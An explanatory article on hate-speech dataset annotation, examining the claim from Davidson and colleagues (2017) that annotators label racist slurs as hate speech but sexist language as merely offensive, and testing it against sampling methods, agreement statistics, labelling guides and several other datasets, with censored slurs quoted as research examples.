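# Why annotators label racist slurs as hate speech and sexist language as merely offensive

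## What do "hate speech" and "offensive language" mean in a labelled dataset?

Most definitions describe hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or sex. Offensive language is a looser category of swearing, insults and crude jokes that are likely to upset somebody but don't amount to hate speech. Abuse detectors, which are programs that flag abusive posts automatically, have to tell the two apart. They learn to do so from an annotated corpus, or dataset, of thousands of posts that people have read and labelled by hand as "hate speech" or "offensive". They are given no definition of either term beyond these labels.

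Datasets do not share a single definition of these labels. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 71 used a definition from earlier work, 41 used their own, and 23 reported none. The United Nations definition appears repeatedly. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026), in *MexHat*, gave it to the annotators of a set of Mexican Spanish video clips. It covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are", and the grounds it names include religion, ethnicity, race and gender. A trait on such a list is called a protected characteristic. The group that a post attacks, such as women or Muslims, is its target group.

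A slur is a word that demeans people as members of a group. A gendered insult, such as "b*tch", relies on sex or gender to offend, but a speaker may use it about one woman, a man or a difficult exam without meaning anything about women in general. Misogyny is hostility towards women. Sexism is broader, and *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) defines it as prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination on the basis of sex, including the claim that women need to be protected. Few people would call that claim hate speech, and it isn't under a definition that requires hatred or insult. Annotators can therefore consistently label some sexist posts as less than hate speech. It is harder to explain why they do so when the sexist posts are as hostile as the racist ones in the same dataset.

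### From posts to labels

Abuse makes up a small share of ordinary traffic, so a random sample would contain mostly harmless posts. Most researchers search for abuse instead. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword sampling, which means collecting posts that contain words from a prepared list. The choice of search term greatly affects the share of offensive posts collected. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) found in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* that 5.9% of tweets containing "they are" were offensive, compared with 58.9% of tweets that Twitter's own filter had marked unsafe.

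Searching this way teaches a detector to equate abuse with certain words and leaves out subtler abuse, as Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*. It can also mean that the tweets in two categories of one dataset come from very different sources. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled 1,972 tweets as racist and 3,383 as sexist. Nine users wrote all the racist tweets, many of which were about Islam and Judaism. The sexist tweets came from 613 users, many of them viewers of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, complaining about the female contestants.

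Next the researchers write a labelling guide. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) adopts a distinction between prescriptive and descriptive guides. Annotators following a prescriptive guide apply one rule, whatever they think themselves. A descriptive guide is meant to collect their opinions, so disagreement is treated as a finding rather than a mistake. The paper classifies 18 of 22 well-known datasets as prescriptive.

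Then several people label each post. They may be crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), students or subject experts. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) tried out 621 crowd workers, kept 253, and had three of them label each of 20,148 posts. The majority decided the final label. The researchers left 919 posts out of their analysis because all three annotators had chosen different labels.

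Majority voting can exaggerate differences in how annotators judge posts. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain racist post hate speech, 40% would say the same of a certain sexist post, and everyone else would choose "offensive". If three randomly chosen annotators vote on each post, the racist one is labelled hate speech about 65% of the time and the sexist one about 35%. The 20-point gap in annotators' opinions becomes a gap of about 30 points in the labels, and with five annotators it would be about 37. If the published file holds only the final label, its users can't tell a split vote from a unanimous one.

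### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how far their annotators agreed, and a bare percentage is a poor way to do it. Say two annotators answer "hate speech or not?" for 100 invented posts. Both say yes to 20 posts and no to 60, and they split over the other 20, ten each way. They agree 80% of the time. But each said yes to 30 posts, so if they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

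κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each label ten out of 100 posts as hate speech but never choose the same post, they still agree on 80% of the posts, but only on ones that neither labelled as hate speech. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa falls to about −0.11. This case is realistic because hate speech is often the rarest label in a dataset.

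Related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, measure agreement among larger groups of annotators. Published scores vary widely. *AHA-Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for a yes/no question about Arabic memes, after several rounds of training. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reports an average alpha of 0.15 for English tweets, where crowd workers answered five questions. Some of the higher scores come from very small samples. Zampieri and colleagues' kappa of 0.83 comes from 21 tweets in a trial round. In the main round, two annotators gave a tweet identical labels on every question about 60% of the time.

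A high agreement score does not make the labels right. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) observe in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* that several raters can agree on a biased judgement. For example, annotators who all regarded sexism as mild rudeness would produce a high kappa.

### Four ways of asking

The invented post "Women are b*tches and not one of them should run a company" contains a gendered insult and plainly targets women. Its label depends first on which labels annotators can choose from.

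In the simplest scheme, annotators decide only whether an item is hateful or not. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) used it in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* for tweets about immigrants and women, so hatred of either group gets the same label. *AHA-Memes* labels rudeness without a protected target "not hateful", along with everything harmless.

A three-class scheme adds a middle category. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, asked annotators to choose between hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. Mathew and colleagues adopted the same three classes. A larger Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, described in *HateCheck* (2020), has the labels "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "normal", so its annotators faced much the same choice.

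Annotation guides draw the line between hate speech and offensive language in different places. Davidson and colleagues count language meant "to humiliate, or to insult the members of the group" as hate speech. Toraman and colleagues, who labelled 100,000 tweets in 2022, reserve "hate" mainly for threats, incitement and calls for harm based on some trait, according to *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024). They label a tweet that insults or humiliates a group only "offensive", so an annotator who followed both guides faithfully could give the same post two different labels.

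*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses a stricter rule, modelled on Twitter's own policy. It defines hate as an attack on a protected group, including groups defined by gender, and offensive language as abuse that targets no protected group. Under this rule, an attack on women as women always counts as hate. The first author also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. This review could catch tweets wrongly marked as hateful, but it would have missed any sexist tweet that all the annotators had marked as offensive.

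Waseem and Hovy use three classes, racism, sexism and neither, with no separate class for offensive language. Their eleven criteria start with the use of "a sexist or racial slur", and sexism counts as hate speech by definition. But when an outside annotator reviewed the labels, 85% of the disagreements were over sexism, and nearly all the changed labels became "neither".

The remaining approach splits the judgement into separate questions. Zampieri and colleagues ask whether a tweet is offensive, then whether it has a target, then whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. They have no "hate speech" label, though they remark that insults to groups largely correspond to what people mean by the term. Ousidhoum and colleagues ask about the type of hostility, the trait attacked and the group, among other things, and annotators can label a tweet both hateful and offensive.

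Kennedy and colleagues go furthest. They combine ten graded questions into one severity scale that runs from supportive speech through bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence to genocide. Their statistical model also allows for the annotator:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator picks answer k rather than the one below it. These log-odds rise with θ, the hatefulness of the comment. They fall with δ, the difficulty of the question, with α, the annotator's general reluctance to give high ratings, and with τₖ, the difficulty of that particular step. Including α corrects for annotators who are strict or lenient in general. But each annotator has only one α, so someone who is strict about racism and relaxed about sexism gets the same correction for both, and the difference stays in the data.

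| Scheme | Label for the invented post | Where it goes if annotators think it merely rude |
|---|---|---|
| Hate or not | Hate | Not hate, with the harmless posts |
| Hate, offensive or neither | Hate, or offensive under a narrow guide | Offensive |
| Racism, sexism or neither | Sexism | Neither |
| Separate questions | Offensive; target: women; severity: hostile | Offensive; target: women; lower severity |

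The labelling gap is the tendency to label racist content hate speech and comparable sexist content only offensive. As the right-hand column shows, it can appear directly only when annotators must choose between the two labels. With a yes/no question about hate speech, the same attitude would lower the share of sexist posts marked as hate, and a researcher could find it only by sorting the posts by target and comparing. With separate questions, annotators can label a post both offensive and hateful. Cercas Curry and colleagues favour separate questions on principle. They argue that culture determines whether a post carries a sexist stereotype, whereas the offence it causes is personal, so a single choice between the two mixes up different things.

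### Who is under attack, and how openly

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) noted in *Understanding Abuse* that labelling schemes contradicted one another, because Waseem and Hovy's hate speech label included messages that other guides treated as only derogatory or offensive. They proposed sorting abuse by whether it targets a specific person or entity (directed) or a whole category of people (generalised), and by whether it is explicit or has to be inferred (implicit).

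"You're a sad little f*ck" is directed and explicit. Directed and implicit abuse can look like a compliment. One of the paper's examples is a sarcastic remark to a man about which beauty salon he had visited. A racial slur in a remark about Black people in general is generalised and explicit. Lines such as "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" are generalised and implicit, and the reader has to know who "they" are. The invented post is generalised and explicit. "Shut up, you stupid b*tch" is also explicit, but it is directed, and it is debatable whether it is a statement about women.

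Waseem and colleagues expected annotators to agree more readily on directed abuse because it has an identifiable victim. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they compare 93% agreement in a cyberbullying study with kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech, and percentages and kappas aren't comparable. The examples in their typology are more useful. Those of generalised abuse concern ethnic groups, Jews and gay people, and none attacks women as a group, while the "b*tches" example insults one person. If abuse of women is more often directed at individuals, annotators who reserve "hate speech" for attacks on whole groups will use the label less for it, even if they take sexism seriously.

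Davidson and colleagues reported in 2017 that their annotators treated racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive. It is unclear how solid that finding is, whether it recurs elsewhere, and what causes it. People may use "b*tch" casually far more often than they use the worst racial slurs, and keyword sampling may then fill a dataset with those casual uses. Annotators may also find contempt for women more normal than contempt for a race. If so, the gap should survive a matched comparison, which keeps the text the same and changes only the group under attack. The instructions may also have influenced the annotators. Some scholars point to the law, since hate speech statutes in a number of countries developed around race and religion and left out sex. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

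## What did the 2017 Twitter study find, and how strong is its evidence?

Davidson and colleagues wanted to fix a fault in earlier detectors, which flagged almost any tweet containing an offensive word as hate speech. They pointed out that people quote rap lyrics with "h\*e" and "b\*tch" in them, some African Americans use "n\*gga" in everyday conversation, and teenagers use "f\*g" while playing video games. They did not want to count any of this as hate speech, so they gave their annotators a middle label, "offensive but not hate speech". They did not set out to compare racism with sexism, and made their remark about sexism only when they looked over the results, which explains much of what is missing from the evidence for it.

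### From a word list to 25,000 tweets

The researchers started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, put the number of search terms at 1,000. The researchers searched Twitter for the listed terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the list. They set no quota for each word or target group, so a word that people type a hundred times as often as another takes up roughly a hundred times as much of the sample.

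The sample may also come from fewer people than this design suggests. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, tried to collect the tweets again and recovered about 18,000 of them, from only 741 users. A random draw across 33,458 timelines should have reached far more people, and neither paper explains the difference. The hate speech did not come from just a few people, though, since 566 users wrote at least one of the tweets with that label.

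Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labeled the tweets. All the workers were in the United States, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). They received a definition of hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members, along with a paragraph of further explanation. They were told to judge the whole tweet and the context they could infer from it, and warned that a particular word, however offensive, does not necessarily make a tweet hate speech.

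The definition lists no protected characteristics, so an insult to women as a group meets it just as an insult to Black people does. But the 2017 paper doesn't reproduce the paragraph that explained the definition to annotators, and one example in such a text can determine how they label sexist language. The survey in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) opened with an attack on a religious group as its example of hate speech, and its example of offensive language was "Stop acting like a b\*tch and grow up already." If the 2017 paragraph contained a similar example, the annotators may have been following instructions when they labeled sexist language as merely offensive.

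According to *HateCheck*, 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators and the rest had four to nine. Tweets got more than three when the first judgements looked unreliable. The majority decided the label, and the researchers dropped about 200 tweets that had no majority.

### What the annotators chose

| Label | Tweets by majority | Tweets by unanimous vote | Count in the released file |
|---|---|---|---|
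| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 1,430 |
| Offensive but not hate speech | 76% | 53% | 19,190 |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 4,163 |

Although annotators all read the same definition of hate speech, they agreed much less about that label than about the other two. About 70% of the majority decisions for "offensive" and for "neither" were unanimous, compared with roughly a quarter of those for hate speech. The paper reports a 92% agreement score from CrowdFlower but doesn't explain how the company calculated it. The score can't be the share of tweets on which everyone agreed, because the unanimous percentages in the table add up to only 66%.

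The researchers next trained a classifier on these labels, giving weights to words, short phrases and features such as sentiment and reading difficulty. Its overall precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90, but a program that always answered "offensive" would be right about 77% of the time. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44, meaning that 44% of the tweets it flagged as hate speech had that label. Recall was 0.61, meaning that it found 61% of the tweets with the label. At those rates, it would flag about 2,000 tweets in the released data as hate speech, including about 870 of the 1,430 labeled that way.

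Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers trained the final model on the entire dataset and then inspected its predictions for those same tweets. When Davidson and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the same data in 2019 and tested it on tweets they had held back, its precision for hate speech was 0.32 and its recall 0.53.

### Where the claim about sexism comes from

Davidson and colleagues based this claim on reading through the model's predictions. The tweets that the model rated most likely to be hate speech tended to contain several racial or homophobic slurs, while those it correctly classed as offensive tended to contain curse words, often sexist ones. They inferred that annotators "appear to consider" racist and homophobic terms hateful and sexist terms only offensive. In the paper's conclusion, they drop the word "appear" and write that people see sexist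 language as "merely offensive".

The evidence for this finding is thin, given how much later work has relied on it. The paper contains no table of labels by target group and no count of sexist tweets, so a reader can't work out what share of sexist tweets ended up in either class. It also has no matched comparison. The conclusion sets racist and homophobic *slurs* against sexist *language*, which is a much wider category. The researchers report that "n\*gga" and "f\*g" occur in both classes, while they associate "n\*gger" and "f\*ggot" with hate speech. In effect, they compared the harshest racial and homophobic slurs with the most common gendered insults.

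The paper's examples add little evidence. One of the two offensive tweets it quotes asks why somebody is worried about "that other h\*e", and the other approves of a Kendrick Lamar lyric that sorts women into b\*tches, h\*es and women. The second is arguably demeaning to women, but neither is an obvious case of hatred that annotators missed. Another example points the other way, because most annotators labelled a tweet complaining that "curiosity is a b\*tch" as hate speech. The researchers guess that they took Curiosity for a person. If that guess is right, those annotators were willing to call a gendered insult hateful when they thought it was aimed at a person.

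Because 77% of the tweets in the dataset are labeled offensive, most tweets of almost any kind will have that label. Finding that sexist tweets are usually labeled offensive is therefore weak evidence that annotators treat them differently from racist tweets, unless racist tweets usually aren't. The paper doesn't report the share for either group.

### What the mix of words could do by itself

The released counts show how keyword sampling could have produced the pattern even if the annotators had no bias. The dataset has 4,163 tweets labeled "neither", some of which were collected only because Hatebase lists ordinary words such as "bird" and "charlie". Of the other 20,620 tweets, 1,430 are labeled hate speech and 19,190 offensive.

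Those totals are real, but the rest of this example is invented. Suppose 16,000 of the tweets contain a gendered insult and 4,620 contain a racial or homophobic slur. Suppose also that most of the gendered insults are lyrics, banter and complaints, so only 400 of the 16,000 tweets attack women as a group, while 1,800 of the 4,620 attack a racial group or gay people. Finally, suppose the annotators apply a single standard, labeling 65% of the attacks hate speech, whoever the target is, and all the other tweets offensive.

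| Word in the tweet | Tweets | Attacks on a group | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Share labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered insult | 16,000 | 400 | 260 | 15,740 | 1.6% |
| Racial or homophobic slur | 4,620 | 1,800 | 1,170 | 3,450 | 25.3% |
| Total | 20,620 | 2,200 | 1,430 | 19,190 | 6.9% |

Tweets with a racial or homophobic slur are about 16 times as likely to be labeled hate speech, although these annotators treat equal attacks equally. Anyone who read the tweets labeled hate speech and those labeled offensive would notice slurs in the first group and sexist words in the second, much as the researchers did.

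Biased annotators could produce the same labels. Suppose instead that 2,000 of the 16,000 tweets attack women, and that annotators call only 13% of those attacks hate speech while still using that label for 65% of racist and homophobic ones. The result is again 260 hate speech labels and 15,740 offensive ones, but now 1,740 of the tweets labeled merely offensive are attacks on women. Telling the two cases apart would require someone to read the tweets that contain gendered insults and count the real attacks.

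### The labels by keyword

The closest published breakdown comes from Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*. They checked the 24,783 tweets against 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 swear words from another list, and found at least one match in 24,563 of them. When they sorted the matches by topic, gendered slurs were more common than general swearing. General swearing was far more common in two other Twitter datasets, whose creators sampled less directly from lists of slurs.

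Gendered slurs were more frequent in the offensive class than in the hate class and seldom appeared under "neither". Ethnic slurs were more frequent in the hate class than in the offensive class, but they were also common under "neither". Slurs about sexual orientation were fairly common in the hate class and very rare elsewhere. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) analyzes posts in three similar classes and reports comparable results. Obscene words predicted both hate speech and offensive language well, while words for ethnic or social groups, such as "jew" and "queer", and slurs for Black and gay people distinguished the hate class.

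This matches what Davidson and colleagues noticed, but either set of invented annotators would produce the same pattern. Yin and Zubiaga report the share of each class that contains a given type of word, while the claim about sexism concerns the share of tweets with that type of word that annotators call hate speech. These shares can differ widely because the offensive class is 13 times the size of the hate class. If ethnic slurs appeared in 40% of the hate tweets and 10% of the offensive ones, they would appear in 572 hate tweets and 1,919 offensive ones, so most of the tweets with ethnic slurs would still be labelled offensive.

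The released file records how many annotators chose each label, and *hate speech offensive*, a copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, displays the first 100 tweets. These are not a random sample, because the file is in rough alphabetical order. Tweets that begin with punctuation come first, and many of those are retweets or quotations. Still, they give a good idea of what the keyword search collected. Excluding a joke about cats, 82 of the 100 contain "b\*tch", "h\*e" or "p\*ssy", and all 82 have the majority label "offensive". They include a tweet admiring a sports car and another quoting a film line about stolen Tic Tacs.

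Thirteen of the 100 tweets contain "n\*gga" or a variant of it, and the majority label for all thirteen is also "offensive." In eight of the thirteen, however, one annotator voted for hate speech. Among the 72 tweets with a gendered insult and no such word, only seven got a vote for hate speech. This is some evidence that individual annotators were more likely to see hatred in a racial word than in a gendered one, even where the majority labels do not show it. But the count is small, the tweets come from an unrepresentative part of the file, and they differ in more than their slurs.

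A few tweets are better evidence for the claim. One jokes that going back to school is worse than "the h\*es who attend it", which insults a group of female students, and all three annotators labeled it offensive. Another applies an anti-Mexican slur to one man, and all three of its annotators labeled it hate speech. Under the definition they were given, the first seems at least as strong a candidate for hate speech as the second. But three annotators labeled a tweet calling someone a "f\*ggot" only offensive, so annotators weren't consistent about homophobic slurs either.

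Davidson and colleagues acknowledged part of the sampling problem in 2019. Some Hatebase terms were more common on Twitter than others, so the search over-sampled them, and with them African American English. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, used software to estimate each tweet's dialect and found more than twice as many tweets in African American English as in Standard American English. Annotators had labelled 93% of the African American English tweets offensive and 4% hate speech, so dialect is hard to separate from the gendered insults in the offensive class. The paper also breaks the labels down by the probable gender of the person tweeting, which does not identify tweets that attack women.

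### The appeal to earlier work, and to bias

Davidson and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the findings of Waseem and Hovy, though it is hard to see how it could be. Waseem and Hovy had no "offensive" class, so their annotators could not mark sexism as the lesser offence. Davidson and colleagues criticise them for this a page or so earlier, saying that they conflate hate speech with offensive language.

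The comparison most likely comes from Waseem and Hovy's outside reviewer, who often changed "sexist" to "neither". She did not think the disputed tweets, such as a complaint about "horrible" lemon tarts on a cooking programme, were sexist at all, so her changes don't show whether she considered sexism hateful. She was also only one person, a 25-year-old student of gender studies, and Waseem and Hovy kept to the stricter reading in many of these cases. Their paper gives some support to a different claim, that people find sexism harder to recognise than racism.

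Davidson and colleagues blame social bias for the difference in labels. "Our classifications of hate speech tend to reflect our own subjective biases," they write, and they want future work to identify and correct those biases. This may be right, but it fits poorly with their introduction, which gives "h\*e" and "b\*tch" in rap lyrics as examples of language that detectors should not treat as hate speech. An annotator who labels a quoted lyric "offensive" is making the distinction they wanted, and changing that label to hate speech would bring back the error that the middle category was meant to remove. Bias is the better explanation only for tweets that express real contempt for women, and they never estimate how many of those there are.

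In a 2019 follow-up paper, the researchers tested five datasets for racial bias. They did not examine gender or sexuality, but wrote that bias there was "also likely to exist". The release page for the data, *hate speech and offensive language*, directs users to that paper and includes a request to read about the problems others have reported before using the data.

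## Does the same gap appear in other datasets?

Davidson and colleagues published no labels by target group, so their paper can't show whether annotators were more lenient toward sexism than racism. Another dataset might, if it lets us compare the share of abusive posts about women that annotators labeled hate speech rather than offensive language with the same share for abusive posts about a racial or ethnic group. If annotators label 30 out of 100 abusive posts about Black people as hate speech but only 15 out of 100 about women, the dataset has a gap, whatever its cause.

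Few datasets can be used to check for the same gap. Annotators must have been able to choose between "hate speech" and "offensive", someone must have recorded whom each post attacked, and the researchers must not have changed the proportions afterwards. Most of the well-known datasets fail at least one of these conditions.

### Tweets about gender and tweets about race

The clearest figures come from a pair of datasets in English and Turkish. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz collected 100,000 tweets in each language, with 20,000 on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sport. The search terms they list are mostly neutral words, such as "female" and "transgender" for gender or "immigrant" and "African" for race, so their sample avoids the main weakness of the 2017 sample, which was drawn using a list of slurs.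 Five annotators from a pool of 20 students, 13 of them women, labelled each tweet as hate, offensive or normal.

Annotators labelled 1,541 of the English tweets about race as hate and 3,846 as offensive, so hate makes up 29% of the abusive tweets on that topic. For gender, the counts are 1,313 and 6,431, and the share is 17%. The other three topics fall between 20% and 22%. In Turkish, the share is 51% for race and 30% for gender, again the lowest of the five topics.

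The English gap comes mostly from offensive tweets. Hate makes up similar shares of the race tweets (7.7%) and the gender tweets (6.6%), but the gender topic has about 2,600 more offensive tweets. Either annotators labeled some hateful sexism as merely offensive, or people are ruder when they tweet about gender. The Turkish gender topic also has far fewer hateful tweets than the race topic, 2,780 against 5,095.

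These are topics, though, and a topic doesn't reliably show who is under attack. The gender keywords include "gay" and "lesbian" as well as "female" and "male". One published example of hate in the gender topic attacks an opponent of gay marriage. It quotes someone who says they can't live in a world with legal gay marriage, and replies "Okay, so die." Another example calls a self-proclaimed atheist "b\*tch", and Toraman and colleagues count it under religion.

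The guide is a bigger problem because it reserves "hate" mainly for threats and incitement, so a high hate share may mean only that a topic attracts threats. In Turkish, politics has the highest share (64%), and sport (46%) is well above gender, although people don't usually think of party supporters and football fans as targets of hate speech. If abuse of women consists more of contempt than of threats, annotators who followed the guide exactly would produce a gap without being lenient.

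Moderation may have distorted the English figures too. Toraman and colleagues found nearly four times as many hate tweets in Turkish as in English, and suggest that Twitter moderates English more strictly. If so, the English dataset contains the hate tweets that moderators missed, and it's unclear whether they missed more racism or more sexism.

### Women, Muslims and Jews in HateXplain

HateXplain has the same three labels as the 2017 dataset, but its annotators also recorded which groups a post targets. Mathew and colleagues counted a group as a target if at least two of the three annotators chose it. They report the three most frequent targets under each label, but not the number of posts for each group. For hate speech, the three were Black people ("African" in the dataset), Muslims and Jews. For offensive language, they were women, Black people and gay people.

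The top three targets for each label are enough to show the direction of the gap. Women are in the top three for offensive language and Muslims aren't, so the dataset has at least as many offensive posts about women as about Muslims. Muslims are in the top three for hate speech and women aren't, so it has at least as many hateful posts about Muslims as about women. The share labelled hate speech therefore can't be higher for women than for Muslims, and it is almost certainly lower. The same is true when women are compared with Jews and, if the paper lists the groups in order of frequency, with Black people.

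Abuse of gay people, however, is treated like abuse of women, as offensive rather than hate speech, although Davidson and colleagues had grouped homophobic terms with racist ones. One published example, a sneer at "tween d\*kes", is labelled offensive.

Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. In the posts labelled hate speech, the three most common were a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and "moslems". In the offensive posts they were "retarded", "b\*tch" and "white", and these three words appear in 47% of the offensive posts. This resembles what Davidson and colleagues saw when they read through their model's predictions, partly because Mathew and colleagues included the 2017 word list in their search list.

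The gap in HateXplain may also come from where its posts were collected. About 55% come from Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right, and the rest from Twitter. Annotators labeled 62% of the abusive Gab posts as hate speech, compared with 23% of the abusive Twitter posts. If most of the antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts come from Gab and most of the posts about women from Twitter, the difference between the platforms could account for much of the difference between the groups. Counting the targets within each platform would settle this, and the released data should make that possible.

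### Why HatEval's equal shares mean little

In the English test set of HatEval, the 2019 competition dataset about women and immigrants, exactly 42% of the tweets about each group are hateful. In the Spanish training set, the figures are 41.4% for women and 41.9% for immigrants. Without the surrounding text, a reader might take these figures as a counterexample and conclude that annotators treated misogyny and xenophobia alike.

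But the organisers chose those proportions. Basile and colleagues explain that only about 10% of the tweets they had annotated contained hate speech, and that they over-represented the hateful ones in the release to give competitors a more balanced dataset. They don't break down the original 10% by target. Even if annotators had labelled 15% of the tweets about immigrants hateful and 5% of those about women, the published shares would look much the same. The annotators also had no "offensive" option.

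HatEval is more useful for its other two labels, which the organisers did not adjust. One records whether a hateful tweet attacked an individual or a group. In the English training data, 65% of the hateful tweets about women attacked an individual, compared with 6% of those about immigrants. In Spanish, the figures were 88% and 14%. This fits the suspicion that abuse of women is more often personal.

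In HatEval, though, annotators did label attacks on individual women as hate speech. One of its examples is a Spanish tweet that tells Victoria Donda, an Argentine politician, to shut up and calls her trash. The annotators had guidelines that explicitly defined hate speech against women, and they could answer only yes or no. The final label was the majority of three votes, one from the crowd and one from each of two experts, so the experts could outvote the crowd.

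The remaining label records whether a hateful tweet is aggressive, which includes inciting violence. In the English training data, 30% of the hateful tweets about women were aggressive, compared with 55% of those about immigrants. If a researcher relabelled these tweets under a narrow guide like that of Toraman and colleagues, counting only the aggressive ones as hate, the guide alone would create a labelling gap, because 70% of the misogynistic tweets would drop to "offensive", compared with 45% of the xenophobic ones.

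In Spanish the order is reversed. Aggressive tweets make up 88% of the hateful ones about women and 69% of those about immigrants. The figure for women looks like a copying error, because it matches the one for attacks on individuals to the second decimal place. But the Spanish test set shows the same order (93% and 50%). The English result may therefore reflect which tweets the search collected more than misogyny in general. The most frequent search words in the English tweets were "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "b\*tch", "h\*e" and "women".

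### Waseem and Hovy, and Founta

Waseem and Hovy, who gave sexism and racism separate labels, marked 20% of their tweets sexist and 12% racist. This difference doesn't show that annotators took sexism more seriously, because the shares depend on the researchers' search terms. At least six of the 17 terms, including "feminazi", "notallmen" and a cooking show's hashtag, come from disputes about feminism or complaints about female contestants. Tweets labelled "neither" have no label for their target, so the labels don't show how many of them were hostile to women.

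The racism class is also narrower than its name suggests. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) report in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. So the comparison is largely between one person's hostility to Islam and several hundred people's remarks about women.

A researcher who wanted to relabel these tweets with an "offensive" option would struggle to find them, because Waseem and Hovy released only the tweet IDs, and others have to use these to download the text from Twitter. Madukwe, Gao and Xue (2020) tried this in June 2020 for *In Data We Trust*, and none of the tweets in the first batch were still available.

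The Twitter dataset that Founta and colleagues released in 2018 looks more promising because annotators had to choose between "hateful" and "abusive". It also relies less on slurs, since Founta and colleagues drew a random sample and added tweets that were more likely to be abusive. Rahman and colleagues calculated that for every 100 hateful tweets in it that contain a word from two standard lists, there are about ten hateful tweets that contain none. For Davidson's dataset and for Waseem and Hovy's, the figure was zero. Founta's dataset should therefore include some sexism expressed without insults, but its labels don't show whom each tweet targets.

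Even the overall split between hateful and abusive tweets is uncertain. Madukwe and colleagues report that 7.5% of the original 80,000 tweets were hateful and 11% abusive, but they also cite a team that recovered 69,000 of the tweets and found 4% hateful and 20% abusive. Deleted tweets can't explain the difference, because the smaller set has more abusive tweets (about 13,800) than the original (8,800). The two sets of percentages must describe different versions of the labels. Rahman and colleagues give a third figure, 5% hateful, for an enlarged version of about 92,000 tweets. That version was released as plain text, so a team could still label the targets by hand.

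### Targets and labels counted separately

Ousidhoum and colleagues recorded both the target and the type of hostility for their English, French and Arabic tweets, but their published table gives the totals for each question separately. Of the 5,647 English tweets, 878 target women, 1,278 are hateful and 4,020 are offensive, and a tweet can be both hateful and offensive. From these totals, annotators could have labeled all 878 tweets about women hateful, or none of them. The actual number can be found only from the tweet-by-tweet file, which the researchers released.

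Comparing the three languages gives weak evidence against the gap. In French, 56% of the tweets attack people for their origin, and under 1% attack them for their gender. If annotators kept "hateful" mainly for racism and xenophobia, the French tweets should have the largest share of "hateful" labels. They have the smallest, at 10%, compared with 23% in both English and Arabic, even though the Arabic tweets include the largest share about gender. The evidence is weak because different annotators worked on each language and the search terms differed.

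How a dataset defines a target can also affect the results. In English, annotators named women as the target group in 878 tweets but gender as the reason for the attack in only 638, so a share calculated from one count could differ noticeably from a share calculated from the other. In at least 240 tweets, they thought the attack was on women but for another reason, such as disability or sexual orientation.

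Some datasets contain almost no sexism. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) sorts its offensive tweets by target and finds 1,815 about origin, ethnicity or country and 21 about gender. Those 21 tweets are 0.3% of the total, too few for a useful comparison between sexism and racism. Women are the target group in 22% of Ousidhoum and colleagues' Arabic tweets. Since both datasets consist of Arabic tweets, the difference probably comes mostly from how the researchers searched and what they counted as an attack on gender.

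The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which Kennedy and colleagues built their ten-question severity scale, may be the best place to test the gap. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva and colleagues (2022) describe target labels for eight groups and 42 subgroups, along with details about the annotators. The free version covers seven groups. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports that race and gender are the most common targets and that only 48 comments have no target, so there should be plenty of comments about women and about racial groups to compare.

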